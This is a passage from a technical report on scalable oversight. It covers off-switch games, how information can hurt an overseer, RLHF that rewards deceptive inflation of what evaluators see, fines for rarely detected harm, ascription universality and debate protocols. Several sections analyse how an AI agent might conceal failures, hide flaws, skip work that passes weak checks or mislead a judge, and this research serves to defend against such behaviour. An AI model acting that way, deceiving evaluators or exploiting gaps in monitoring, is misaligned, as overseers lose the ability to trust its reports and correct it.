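If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to wait every time, for an average of 1. If the human sees the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run type A code without asking and wait only with type B, for an average of 4/3. When the assistant waits, the human can then infer that the code is type B, and so knows enough to approve it on version 1.1 and refuse it on version 1.0. The human couldn't infer this if the assistant always waited.

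Taking information away from the assistant or letting it send more messages can also make it defer less. But neither more evidence nor more messages can lower the payoff of the best joint plan, as long as each side knows how the other will behave. If the assistant can send everything it has seen, it can always leave the decision to the human.

Garber and colleagues also consider a human who infers nothing from the assistant's decision to wait. Giving this human better evidence sometimes lowers the payoff, though giving the assistant better evidence still can't. An assistant that shares the human's aims could therefore have a reason to keep the human less informed.

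Tong gives an example of a human who doesn't treat a request for approval as evidence. A warehouse operator thinks a robot's proposed grasp has a 70% chance of being safe, with a payoff of 430, and a 30% chance of being hazardous, with a payoff of −840. The operator expects a gain of 49, so is content to let the robot proceed. The robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. Asking the operator would reduce the payoff by 100, and an operator who sees the request as routine would still expect a gain of 49 and say yes. The robot therefore goes ahead without asking, and the stack falls.

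If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator will know from the request to stop the grasp. Although the robot thinks there is only a 50% chance that its operator would mind the hazard, this understanding is worth 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average, compared with never asking. The operator could also learn about the hazard by watching what happens, but usually only after an item has been dropped or a stack has fallen.

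The operator can believe the robot's request because the robot shares the operator's aims. A robot that gained something from the grasp would have no reason to ask.

### How information can hurt

A person making a decision alone can't expect to lose by learning more, because they can always act as they would have without the information. This is the easy half of Blackwell's theorem. This guarantee fails when someone else is also making choices and knows what the person will learn.

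Suppose an agent wants to build the laboratories and the overseer prefers the computers. The agent can start building before it has approval, though this lowers its own payoff. If the overseer then refuses, they have to clean up a half-built site. Each cell gives the overseer's payoff and then the agent's.

| | Overseer approves | Overseer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent waits | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Agent starts early | 1, 1 | 0, −1 |

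If the overseer has to decide without knowing whether building has begun, the agent is better off waiting, whatever the overseer does. So the agent waits, and the overseer refuses and gets 3. Now suppose the overseer installs a camera at the site and the agent knows about it. If the agent starts early, the overseer will see this and approve, because approving gets them 1 and refusing gets them 0. The agent therefore starts early, and the overseer gets 1. The overseer would like to promise to ignore the camera, but once the site is half-built they would no longer want to keep that promise.

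Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, mention this disadvantage of seeing another player's move as a standard case. They prove that in nearly every game, some small change that gives a player more information would leave that player worse off, unless there are limits on how the game may change. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, give examples in which information helps everyone, helps only the player who receives it, helps only the others, or hurts both sides.

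Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that these examples compare two different games. If we put both situations inside one larger game, a player whose own information improves, while everyone else's stays the same, can't end up worse off. For example, if the overseer installed the camera secretly, the agent would still wait and the overseer would still get 3. The harm came from the agent's knowledge that the overseer would be watching. Neyman's point is correct, but it is little help to an overseer whose monitoring is public or easy to guess.

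What an overseer learns before the agent speaks can also change how much the agent reveals. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) studies a receiver who can investigate before hearing from a better-informed sender. Information can't hurt someone who decides alone, but it can hurt the receiver, because the sender's messages depend on what the receiver already believes. This happens in some games with only two states, two actions and two messages. An overseer who does preliminary research may therefore lose more from the agent's less informative messages than they gain from the research.

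This doesn't happen if the players agree about which outcome is best. In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan and colleagues show that everyone benefits from more information in games where one possible combination of payoffs is best for every player. These include games with a shared payoff and problems with a single decision-maker. This fits the finding that more evidence never lowers the best payoff in the off-switch game.

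An outside source may also inform both parties at once, as a published audit would. *Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025) gives an example with two rock bands that must choose whether to play today or tomorrow. A storm will hit the city on one of the two days. If both bands know which day, both play on the sunny one, split the crowd and earn $1 million each. If only the first band knows, the second picks a day at random, and the first averages $1.8 million while the second averages $450,000. Making the forecast public costs the first band $800,000 and lowers the two bands' total from $2.25 million to $2 million.

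In the paper, one public source is at least as useful as another if it can reproduce the other's equilibrium outcomes in every game. The players' private evidence stays fixed, and each source can choose how much of what it knows to announce. Suppose the players have no common knowledge that narrows down the possible worlds, as in the Parkinson's table, and the sources can randomise their announcements. Then one source is at least as useful as another exactly when it refines the other. A source that is more accurate but does not refine the other may be unable to reproduce the other's outcomes.

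The requirement is weaker if the players share a payoff. The first source can then do at least as well as the second whenever each player can combine it with their own evidence to work out everything they could have learned from the second. The second part of Lagziel and colleagues' work extends the comparison to cases where the players do have some common knowledge about which worlds are possible.

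### Training on what the human can see

AI developers often train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human evaluators compare examples of a model's behaviour, a second model learns to predict which examples they prefer, and its predictions become the reward. The evaluators are the overseer here, and what they see may leave out much of what the AI did.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove what this does to the AI's incentives. An evaluator who sees only part of what happened forms a belief about the rest and judges the behaviour by its expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF then favours whichever policy looks best to the evaluator. A policy here is a complete rule for how the AI behaves in each situation. For any policy,

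apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation.

Suppose no policy both looks best and is best. Then the policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the one that is best. By the equation, it must cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that at least one must occur whenever the evaluator's observations are fully determined by what happened.

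Overjustification can waste resources, even though it makes the evaluator's picture more accurate. The paper's analogy is a PhD student who meets with an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time planning. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would leave the advisor better informed but the student worse off.

The evaluator's interpretation of missing information determines which problem appears. In one of the paper's examples, an AI installs software and the evaluator reads a log. If the log doesn't mention one package, the AI may have skipped it, or the installation may have failed without leaving a message. An evaluator who rarely suspects a concealed failure rewards the AI for concealing failures. In another example, successful installations leave no message by default. An evaluator who suspects that the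 AI did nothing then rewards it for producing long logs that the evaluator would rather not read. Neither trust nor suspicion is safe in general, because the right interpretation of a missing message depends on what the AI does.

The problem disappears if the overseer reasons perfectly and knows the agent's policy. In the ten-action example, such an overseer would give 0 to a policy that picks the bad action and 1 to a policy that avoids it, even though the actions look identical. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic, and an overseer who understood the agent that well would hardly need to inspect its actions.

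A more practical idea is to correct for what evaluators couldn't see. If developers know exactly what evaluators believe after each observation, they can look for a value function that would have led evaluators with those beliefs to make the choices they made. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where standard RLHF had chosen the wrong behaviour. The correction led to the best behaviour in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck.

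Even perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough to infer what the evaluator values. If two outcomes always look the same to the evaluator, the feedback can only be used to infer the average value the evaluator gives them. A value function that rates one outcome far too high and the other correspondingly low fits every comparison equally well, and training on it could be disastrous. When no such ambiguity remains, small errors about the evaluator's beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values.

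### Separating the evaluator's aims from their mistakes

People don't form beliefs about every detail of what an AI did. A sequel, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), assumes that evaluators think in terms of a few features that matter to them. In an early RLHF experiment, for example, evaluators sometimes rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. If developers know that the evaluators thought they saw a grasp, they can conclude that people value grasping and train the robot to do that.

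In this model, an evaluator's score is the sum of the features they believe are present, each multiplied by how much they value it. Suppose the evaluator is judging code, and one feature is a security flaw. They give a valid but flawed program a score of 2 because they missed the flaw. If they never notice a flaw in any program, their scores are compatible with any attitude towards flaws, including liking them.

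The evaluator then gives a score of −1 to a second valid program, in which they do notice a flaw. The flaw is the only difference between what they believe about the two programs, so a flaw must be worth −1 − 2 = −3 to them. By their own standards, the first program, whose flaw they missed, is therefore also worth −1, although they gave it 2. Lang and Forré prove that such inferences succeed for every feature if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that evaluators believe they see.

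The result separates what the overseer wants from what they know, which a score mixes together. An overseer can be wrong about many actions and still provide enough information to work out their aims. But applying those aims to a new program requires finding out whether the program has a flaw, and the theory assumes that this can be done.

It also assumes that the developers know what the evaluators believe. Lang and Forré therefore look for a broader model that can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model could. If the broader model leaves no ambiguity, developers can use it in place of the true one. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, which might contain the concepts people use, but they leave testing this to future work. The approach would depend on those representations covering the features that the evaluators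 care about.

### Evidence that the overseer can check

An overseer can also try to get the agent to reveal what it knows. This is easiest when the agent can prove what it has seen. Suppose it can show the overseer the result of the waste test but can't forge it. At the open site, the laboratories are worth 10 if the waste is harmless and −2 if it is toxic. An agent with a harmless result will show it and score 10. An overseer who knows that the agent has run the test can therefore treat silence as proof that the waste is toxic, and score the laboratories at −2. The agent then does best to submit the computers, which are worth 3. The overseer gets the full benefit of the test even though the agent never shows a toxic result.

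The argument is weaker if the overseer isn't sure that the agent has run the test. If there is a 50% chance that it has, the probability of toxic waste after silence is 2/3, and the overseer should score the laboratories at 2. An agent with a toxic result still submits the computers, but so does an agent that hasn't run the test, even though the laboratories would then be worth 4 on average. If the chance of a test is only 25%, the laboratories score about 3.1 after silence, slightly more than the computers, so an agent that has found toxic waste can stay silent and win approval for the laboratories. An overseer therefore gains a lot from knowing which tests the agent has run, even if they can't see the results.

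In the ten-action example, checkable evidence would solve the problem completely. If the agent could prove that an action was good, the overseer could give 1 to actions proven good and 0 to all others. A private benefit of 0.01 would then no longer make the bad action attractive.

Another approach is to add a bonus to the agent's score for being informative. Christiano considered this in his work on informed oversight and argued that it fails whether the bonus has a small weight or a large one. If the weight is small, the agent stays silent whenever telling the truth would lower its score by more than the bonus adds. If the weight is large, the agent starts to choose actions based on how much it can reveal about them rather than how good they are.

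The open site shows that there may be no suitable weight in between. Suppose the waste is toxic, and the bonus is w times the squared change in the overseer's estimate. An overseer who reads nothing into silence offers these rewards:

| What the agent submits | Reward |
|---|---|
| Laboratories, without the test result | 4 |
| Laboratories, with the test result | −2 + 36w |
| Computers | 3 |

The agent always submits the laboratories, never the computers. It reports that the waste is toxic if w is above 1/6 and says nothing if w is below 1/6. A weight above 1/6 would benefit an overseer who can still refuse the plan after reading the report, but it would reward the agent for proposing bad plans and explaining what is wrong with them.

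### Penalties for rarely detected harm

When the agent can't or won't prove what it knows, the overseer may still be able to catch some bad actions by chance. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes making the penalty larger as detection becomes less likely, an idea he traces to Jeremy Bentham. If the agent gains g from a forbidden action and the overseer detects it with probability p, the agent's expected reward is negative when

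fine > g × (1 − p)/p.

At a detection rate of 1%, the fine must be more than 99 times the gain. In the ten-action example, the gain is 0.01, so a fine of 1 would be enough.

Saunders applies this to plagiarism. The overseer can't search a whole library for the source of an essay, but it can compare the essay with a few books picked at random. If this finds the source one time in a thousand, a fine of more than 999 times the gain will deter an agent that knows it has copied. The overseer can know less than the agent, but it needs some chance of looking in the right place, because no fine will deter a bad action that no check could expose.

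The scheme could in principle cover every kind of hidden harm. Saunders suggests forbidding any action if some explanation would show the overseer that it is worse than it looks. This condition closely matches cases where the agent's evidence would lower the score. But Saunders notes that a search through all possible explanations might also find strange ones that persuade the overseer that a good action is bad.

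Mistaken accusations matter more as fines grow. If the check catches misbehavior with probability p and flags honest work with probability r, deterrence depends on the difference p − r, because the agent risks a fine either way. When r is as large as p, no fine, however large, gives the agent a reason to behave well. With a detection rate of 1%, the check must therefore almost never accuse an innocent agent.

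The agent may also be unsure whether its own action is forbidden. Suppose the fine is 100 and a good essay earns 1. An essay on Shakespeare has a 5% chance of accidentally resembling earlier work, and with so many books about him, the check would find such a resemblance half the time. The expected fine is then 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5, which is more than the essay earns, so the agent will write about an obscure blog post instead, even if the overseer would much rather read about Shakespeare.

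A fixed fine also rewards the agent for choosing actions whose faults are hard to find. Saunders proposes dividing the fine by the detection rate for the particular action. The expected fine then depends only on how likely the action is to be forbidden, so the agent gains nothing by making detection harder. But the overseer would need to know the detection rate for each action, which Saunders admits is unrealistic. Using a conservative lower bound on that rate still deters actions the agent knows are forbidden, but it brings back some of the excessive caution.

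All of this assumes the agent understands the penalty before it acts. An agent that learns only from its own rewards can't learn about the penalty until it is caught. At a detection rate of 1%, it will take the forbidden action 100 times, on average, before its first fine.

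## When the agent's advantage comes from computation

In the cases so far, the agent has mostly hidden things it observed. An agent can also know more than the overseer because of something it worked out. Even an overseer with all the same data and much more computing power may know less about the action the agent submits, because the agent did the particular computation that led to that action and the overseer didn't.

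The partial Sudoku, where the agent submits only a fragment of its solution, shows how this happens. The grid needs to be large, say thousands of cells with many solutions, because a computer can solve an ordinary one in a moment. To grade the fragment, the overseer has to search for a full solution that contains it, which can be much harder than finding any solution at all. The agent didn't have to do this search, because it started with a full solution and cut the fragment out of it.

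jessicat makes the same point with a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to run backwards. One example is SHA-256, which turns any string of bits into 256 bits that look random. Suppose the overseer wants an output that comes from some input beginning with 111. The agent picks such an input, applies the function once and submits the result. The overseer could do the same a trillion times without hitting on the agent's output.

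### Answers with and without short proofs

In both cases the agent could give the overseer a proof that is quick to check. For the Sudoku, it could show the rest of the solution, and the overseer would check the rows, columns and boxes. For the function, it could show the input, and the overseer would apply the function once. An overseer can therefore demand a proof and give a low score to any answer without one, just as they could treat silence about the waste test as bad news.

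Now suppose the overseer wants the opposite, a string that does not come from any short input beginning with 111. If "short" means at most 60 further bits, there are about 2⁶¹ such inputs and 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, so an agent that picks 256 bits at random will almost certainly succeed. An agent that picks a short input and applies the function gets a bad string that looks just as random. The input would prove that this string is bad, but nobody knows a short proof that a good string is good. The overseer could check a string by trying all the inputs, but at a billion per second this would take about 73 years.

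The plagiarised essay is like this second case. The original book proves that the agent copied, but even an honest agent can't easily show that no similar book exists.

| What the overseer wants | Short proof that the answer is good | Short proof that it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| A fragment of a Sudoku solution | The rest of the solution | None known in general |
| An output from an input beginning with 111 | The input | None known |
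| A string that is not such an output | None known | The input |
| A picture with no hidden message | None known | The message and how to read it |
| An original essay | None known | The source |

A commenter on jessicat's post drew this distinction and pointed out that realistic plans will have many arguments for and against them. The arguments against a plan are hard to obtain because the agent that knows them would lower its own score by revealing them. Giving it a bonus for being informative distorts its choice of action, as the open site showed.

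For the random string, the overseer can require the agent to generate its answer in a provably random way. For example, the agent could commit to a string, and the overseer could then combine it with their own coin tosses. jessicat doubts that this extends to very different problems, and it would not work for writing an essay, since a string of random letters would be useless.

### A model with an oracle

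Christiano also studied the problem in a model where the parties can query an oracle, which answers one kind of question without showing how. In this model, a wrong answer that takes little computation to produce can pass the check an overseer would naturally make.

For example, suppose the oracle gives two random-looking replies to every 100-bit string: a test result and a 100-bit label. A string is "rare" if its test result begins with 20 zeros, which is true of about one string in a million. The agent must find a rare string and submit its label. This takes the agent about a million queries, and the overseer can make up to a billion.

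The overseer almost certainly can't check the agent's work by doing the same job and comparing results. With a billion queries, the overseer would find about 950 of the roughly 2⁸⁰ rare strings, so they have practically no chance of finding the agent's. They could then only check whether the agent's label resembles the labels they found, which wouldn't help because every label looks like 100 random bits.

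An agent that skips the work and submits 100 random bits therefore also passes, although its answer has about a one in a million chance of being right. If the agent has any reason to avoid making queries, it will skip the work, even though the overseer can make a thousand times as many queries. If the agent had to submit the rare string along with the label, the overseer could detect the skipped work with a single query.

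### Why partitions cannot represent this

If the oracle is a sealed box, a partition can represent its replies as observations. A state then includes every reply the box would give, and each party's partition reflects the replies it has seen. Even if the overseer has seen a billion replies and the agent only a million, the overseer's partition doesn't refine the agent's, because the replies are to different questions.

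When the box is a program that both parties can read, such as SHA-256, whether a label belongs to a rare string is a mathematical fact, so the answer is the same in every possible world. A party that reasons from a partition must therefore give that fact a probability of 1 or 0 before doing any calculation. This means partitions can't represent a case where the agent knows the fact and the overseer doesn't.

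We could treat each calculation as an observation by adding impossible worlds, in which the program has different outputs, but the theory of partitions doesn't specify which of these worlds to include or how likely each should be. The central condition has the same limitation, since it compares conditional expectations and assumes the overseer can work them out. A condition for real reasoners has to start from the estimates they actually hold.

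### Dominance

Christiano proposed such a condition in *Towards formalizing universality*, which he wrote in January 2019. It treats each party's beliefs as a table of expectations, with one number for every quantity that someone might ask about. The numbers don't have to come from perfect reasoning. Let E₁ and E₂ be two such tables, and let plain E stand for the expectations of a third party, the observer. Then E₁ dominates E₂ from the observer's standpoint if

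E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[ E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂) ]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitable property Φ.

For oversight, E₁ holds the overseer's expectations, E₂ holds the agent's, and X is the payoff of some action. The observer doesn't know in advance what either table contains. Φ is a fact the observer might learn about the two tables, such as "the overseer's estimate is about 0.9 and the agent's is about 0.3". The left-hand side is the observer's expectation of X after learning Φ, and the right-hand side is their expectation of the overseer's estimate of X after learning Φ. If the two sides are always equal, the observer adopts the overseer's estimate and ignores the agent's, whatever else they learn about both.

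The 90% and 70% sources show what this rules out. An observer knows how accurate the sources are but hasn't seen either reading, and hears 0.9 from the overseer and 0.3 from the agent. If the agent's reading is a copy of the overseer's that is sometimes flipped at random, the observer should believe 0.9, as dominance requires. If the sources' errors are independent, the observer should believe 0.794, so the overseer doesn't dominate the agent. This is the cross-calibration test with an observer's expectations instead of a long record.

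X has to be bounded, so it can't take arbitrarily large values. Φ has to be simple to define and, in a technical sense, open. If an open property holds, someone can confirm it by checking finitely many table entries to limited precision. For example, "between 0.89 and 0.91" is open, but "exactly 0.9" isn't. Christiano says Φ must at least be open to avoid paradoxes when X depends on the predictions themselves. Let X be 1 if E₁ estimates it at less than 1/2, and 0 otherwise. E₁'s estimate is then always wrong by at least 1/2. Christiano wasn't sure the definition was exactly right, but thought it roughly captured what he wanted.

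Dominance supports a version of the earlier incentive argument. Suppose the agent submits action a rather than b because a has the higher score, and the observer learns this. It is a fact about the tables, so if it counts as a suitable property we can apply the definition to each payoff and subtract:

E[f(a) − f(b) | the agent submits a] = E[S(a) − S(b) | the agent submits a].

The right-hand side cannot be negative, so the observer expects the submitted action to be at least as good as the other. This argument relies on the observer's trust in the overseer, but not on perfect reasoning or on a prior that the overseer and the agent share.

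We can compare dominance with the central condition when the parties have partitions and a common prior, and the observer holds that prior. Each party is certain of its own evidence, so the tables reveal everything that either has seen. Dominance is then equivalent to redundancy for the payoff if X ranges only over the payoffs of the available actions, and to refinement if X ranges over everything. In the second case, X could be the result of the coin toss that only the agent saw. An observer who learned that the agent was certain of heads would expect heads, so the overseer would have to know the result too. Christiano's full definition is therefore more demanding than overseeing a single choice requires.

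### Why a third party judges

We need a third standpoint because even a much better-informed party will be less accurate about some quantities, as when learning that the site was sealed made a lucky estimate worse. A third standpoint also lets us distinguish calculation from luck. Two programs might print the same estimate, one after a long calculation and the other because somebody typed the number in. An observer who hasn't yet seen the results may trust only the first program. Dominance therefore depends on how we describe the computations as well as on the numbers they produce.

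Dominance doesn't guarantee that the overseer is right. Suppose an agent proposes a computer design with a backdoor that an attacker could use. If the overseer dominates the agent, the observer expects the overseer to know about any backdoor that the agent knows will work. An agent might still succeed because an assumption the overseer considered silly happened to be true. The observer has no reason to expect this from a particular agent. But someone who tries thousands of agents and keeps the most successful will tend to select the lucky ones. Christiano therefore compares the overseer with the whole process, including the selection.

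### The objection that the overseer must know everything the observer knows

A commenter on Christiano's post asked what happens if X is a random number that the observer has just thought of. The observer knows X exactly, so the definition requires the overseer's estimate to match it, and no overseer could manage that. The commenter suggested a weaker condition:

E[X | E₁[X]] = E[X | E₁[X], Φ(E₁, E₂)].

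Once the observer has heard the overseer's estimate of X, further facts about the tables should not change the observer's own estimate. The random number is no longer a problem, because nothing in the tables would change the observer's estimate of that number.

A reply in the same thread gave a counterexample. Suppose the overseer and the agent have both seen two coin tosses, and the observer has seen neither. The observer has chosen the second coin without telling the overseer which one it chose, and X is 1 if the chosen coin landed heads. If the first coin landed tails and the second heads, the overseer estimates X at 1/2. An observer who hears this estimate also expects 1/2. But if the observer learns that the overseer is certain the second coin landed heads, the observer's estimate rises to 1. To pass even the weaker test, the overseer would have to know which coin the observer chose.

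Whether an overseer is good enough therefore depends on the beliefs of the person assessing it. In Christiano's example, he can consider a debate judged by Alice trustworthy in this sense only if he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. Similarly, a company's engineers might conclude that their AI serves its users well, while a user with different beliefs disagrees. Christiano thinks we should expect this with any product.

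One possible solution is to judge the overseer from a standpoint that deliberately leaves out some of what we know. When a commenter asked why anyone should trust such a standpoint, Christiano replied with an example. If someone convinced you that you would expect an AI to do good if you knew little chemistry, that would still be fairly reassuring, although the AI might cause a chemical accident that you could have foreseen. He regards the dependence on an observer as a flaw in the definition and hopes for a better one built on justified belief. Philosophers have long worked on justified belief without producing what he needs.

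### What a computation believes

Another difficulty is filling in the agent's table. We can ask the overseer questions and take the answers as their beliefs, but an agent may answer dishonestly or not use language at all. Christiano lists several ways of attributing beliefs to a computation:

- Assume that it is trying to achieve something, and infer which beliefs would make its behaviour sensible. A chess program's moves might suggest that it values a pawn at three tempi (a tempo is the value of one move).
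- Ask how its output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113327, and would have output 0 had the number been composite, then in some sense it knows that the number is prime.
- Look at one part of the computation or one set of conditions. A system that answers differently in Spanish and English might have two sets of beliefs.

The second method depends on what would have happened if a mathematical fact had been false, and Christiano doesn't know whether anyone can make this precise. A commenter objected more broadly that we can't in general work out an agent's preferences from its behaviour, even if we favour simple explanations, and that beliefs seem to present the same problem. The beliefs we attribute to a computation may therefore be partly our own invention.

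Christiano partly avoids this by requiring the overseer to dominate the beliefs that any reasonable method of interpretation would attribute to the agent, rather than choosing a single interpretation. This makes wild interpretations fairly harmless. Someone could claim that an addition program has opinions about what pleases God, but nothing in the program's computation would make those opinions accurate, so they are easy to dominate. The definition still has to exclude unreasonable methods, because the difficult computation must not happen in the interpretation itself. Christiano calls this restriction the definition's biggest source of informality.

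Evan Hubinger describes a related problem in *Nuances with ascription universality*. In his example, an AI system plans to deceive its programmers, and someone replaces it with a lookup table of what it would output in every situation. The table behaves just as badly but contains no deceptive reasoning. Something similar could happen in practice when a powerful system trains a simpler one to imitate it. Christiano replied that an overseer can easily dominate the table itself, so the overseer should be compared with the training process that produced the table. Making a finished model fully transparent may therefore not be enough if its training remains opaque.

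### Ascription universality

No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, because there is always a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore considers a family of overseers, A[C], with one member for each computation C. The family is ascription universal if, for every C, A[C] dominates every set of beliefs that a reasonable method would attribute to C. He hopes that A[C] would need only slightly more resources than C, perhaps some constant multiple.

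In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. In the practical version, it can also use C as a hint. For example, if C trains a neural network, the overseer might consult the training data or share the network's internal representations.

The most important test cases are computations that search through many programs, find one that predicts past data well and then run it on something new. An overseer can't dismiss the winning program's conclusions as incomprehensible, because its record is a good reason to believe them. How hard it is to match those conclusions depends on how the program reaches them:

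- If it makes deductions from a list of axioms, the overseer can check that the axioms explain the data and then follow the same steps.
- If it simulates a room atom by atom, it may contain detailed information about two people in the room, Alice and Bob, without any variable that stands for either. The overseer must find the rule that connects atoms to people.
- If it reasons in an alien way, the overseer may have no argument for why the method works. In Christiano's example, the program fills in a large matrix by maximising a mathematical function of its entries. Each entry stands for some fact about the world, but nothing in the program explains which.

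For the last two cases, Christiano hopes the overseer could search for a translation between the program's internals and familiar facts. The right translation should stand out because it explains both why the program respects the constraints it does and why its predictions succeed. He calls this argument very speculative. He is more optimistic about programs that design other programs, since an overseer who understands the designer's reasons can use them to understand the design. He worries most about methods that work but are opaque.

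### Inspecting the work and amplifying the overseer

An overseer who watched the agent think would get the intermediate results that the partial Sudoku leaves out, if the overseer could recognise them. If the agent's reasoning is like the matrix, a complete transcript may be of little use without a translation.

Amplification, the bootstrapping scheme from the start of the report, tries to give the overseer enough help to do this. Its idealised limit is HCH, an imaginary tree of people in which each person can pass subquestions to others, who can do the same. Christiano thinks that HCH is unlikely to be universal if the people in the tree can receive arbitrary messages, because some messages would make them behave badly. He would restrict the inputs to a set small enough that people behave reasonably. But people can use some of their knowledge only when they see a lot at once, so this restriction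 may remove part of what the overseer needed. He also doubts that any of the practical versions he lists is universal without some further mechanism.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a different source of help in 2018. One AI defends an answer, a second attacks it, and a human judge decides who won. This gives the second AI an incentive to produce the negative arguments that the first has an incentive to hide. In the plagiarism case, the second AI wins by naming the copied source, if it can find it.

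*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large software change might go. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The change's author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, a call to a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the installed version is different, so the judge has to check only a version number.

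In complexity theory, NP is the class of problems for which someone who knows the right evidence can quickly convince a checker with a short proof. In a debate, the first AI instead claims to have an argument that survives every reply, followed by another that survives every reply to that, and so on. With perfect debaters and polynomially many turns, debate lets a judge with modest computing power settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with reasonable memory but possibly enormous time.

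In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, a weakness of debate that arises because real debaters, unlike perfect ones, can't solve every problem that comes up. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A standard test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so they know the argument has a flaw. But finding the flaw means factoring the number, which neither can do. The honest debater has to pick a range at random and will probably pick one where the claim is true.

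An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids this by making the debater write out the entire argument in steps that a human could judge. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting every part in advance.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem without requiring the full argument. Their prover answers the question and breaks the answer into subclaims, and their estimator only has to say how likely the subclaims are to be true. A simplified round goes as follows:

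1. The prover splits the current claim into q subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution for their answers.
3. The prover earns a reward if the estimator's new probabilities don't fit the old one and the prover has correctly said whether the old one was too high or too low. A wrong guess costs the prover points.
4. The prover picks a subclaim, and the next round is about that one.

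After the last round, a human judges the final claim directly. In the prime example, the estimator can be certain that the smaller factor lies in one of the ten ranges while giving each range a probability of 1/10. A prover that doesn't know where the factor is will probably pick a range without it, where the estimator's probability is off by only 1/10. After another round like this, it is off by at most 1/100, so the prover gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw it can't locate.

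Some honest arguments also fail under these rules, so the protocol needs an assumption about how claims depend on evidence. Suppose someone corrupts the correct answers to the subclaims at random, so that each has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. If an argument fails when any one of q true subclaims is changed to false, as in a long mathematical proof, ρ is q. Much empirical science does not depend on every subclaim in this way. For example, suppose we conclude that a drug works if most studies are favourable, and two thirds are. Reversing the majority means overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

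The main theorem has two parts, where d is the depth of the debate:

- **Completeness.** Suppose an honest prover can answer every subclaim, and its argument is ρ-stable, each for at least a fraction 1 − γ of questions. Then on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions its expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness.** Against any prover, some estimator holds the average payoff to at most (fraction of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

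With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover earns at least 1/256. A prover that is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.8/256 + η, so η must be below about 0.0008 to guarantee that the honest prover earns more. The estimator, which may consult the prover at each step of its calculation, grows in proportion to 1/η² and to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. Since q × 2^(3q) is about 1,500 for three subclaims and over ten billion for ten, the protocol can handle only a few subclaims at a time.

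Soundness doesn't require stability. An overseer who wrongly assumes that arguments are stable will reject some correct answers, but a prover still can't gain on average from wrong ones. In an earlier version of the paper, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the definition and the proof.

The proof connects debate to relative efficiency. It shows that an estimator with somewhat more computation than the prover can give probabilities that the prover cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. The prover can't predict which way the estimator's errors go, even though the estimator doesn't know everything the prover knows. This is much easier to achieve than dominance and is enough to remove the prover's incentive to mislead.

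The proof constructs this estimator by repeatedly finding a test that distinguishes the estimates from the truth and adjusting the estimates, which takes only a limited number of rounds. Every round uses the true answers, so nobody could run the procedure in practice. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find one in some other way. The estimator also depends on the particular prover it faces, so the guarantee applies to training that reaches an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds.

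### Newer protocols

A later protocol for the same class of problems, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), removes some of these limitations. The first debater states an answer to every subclaim. The second debater can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues from there.

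Suppose the first debater says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, and that the claim is true if a majority do. If the claim is false, the first debater must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. The second debater picks one of the supposedly favourable papers at random and has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a false description. If the first debater had said that 50 of 99 papers were favourable, the second debater could reject the argument as too sensitive, because a single error could reverse the conclusion.

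For other arguments, a linear program finds the best probabilities for picking each subclaim. It gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That minimum sum is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to the stability parameter ρ. If it is at most ρ at every level, the second debater catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 this is 1/64, so over 293 debates the second debater has at least a 99% chance of catching it. If each claim split into 99 subclaims at every level, checking the whole tree would require judging 970,299 final claims.

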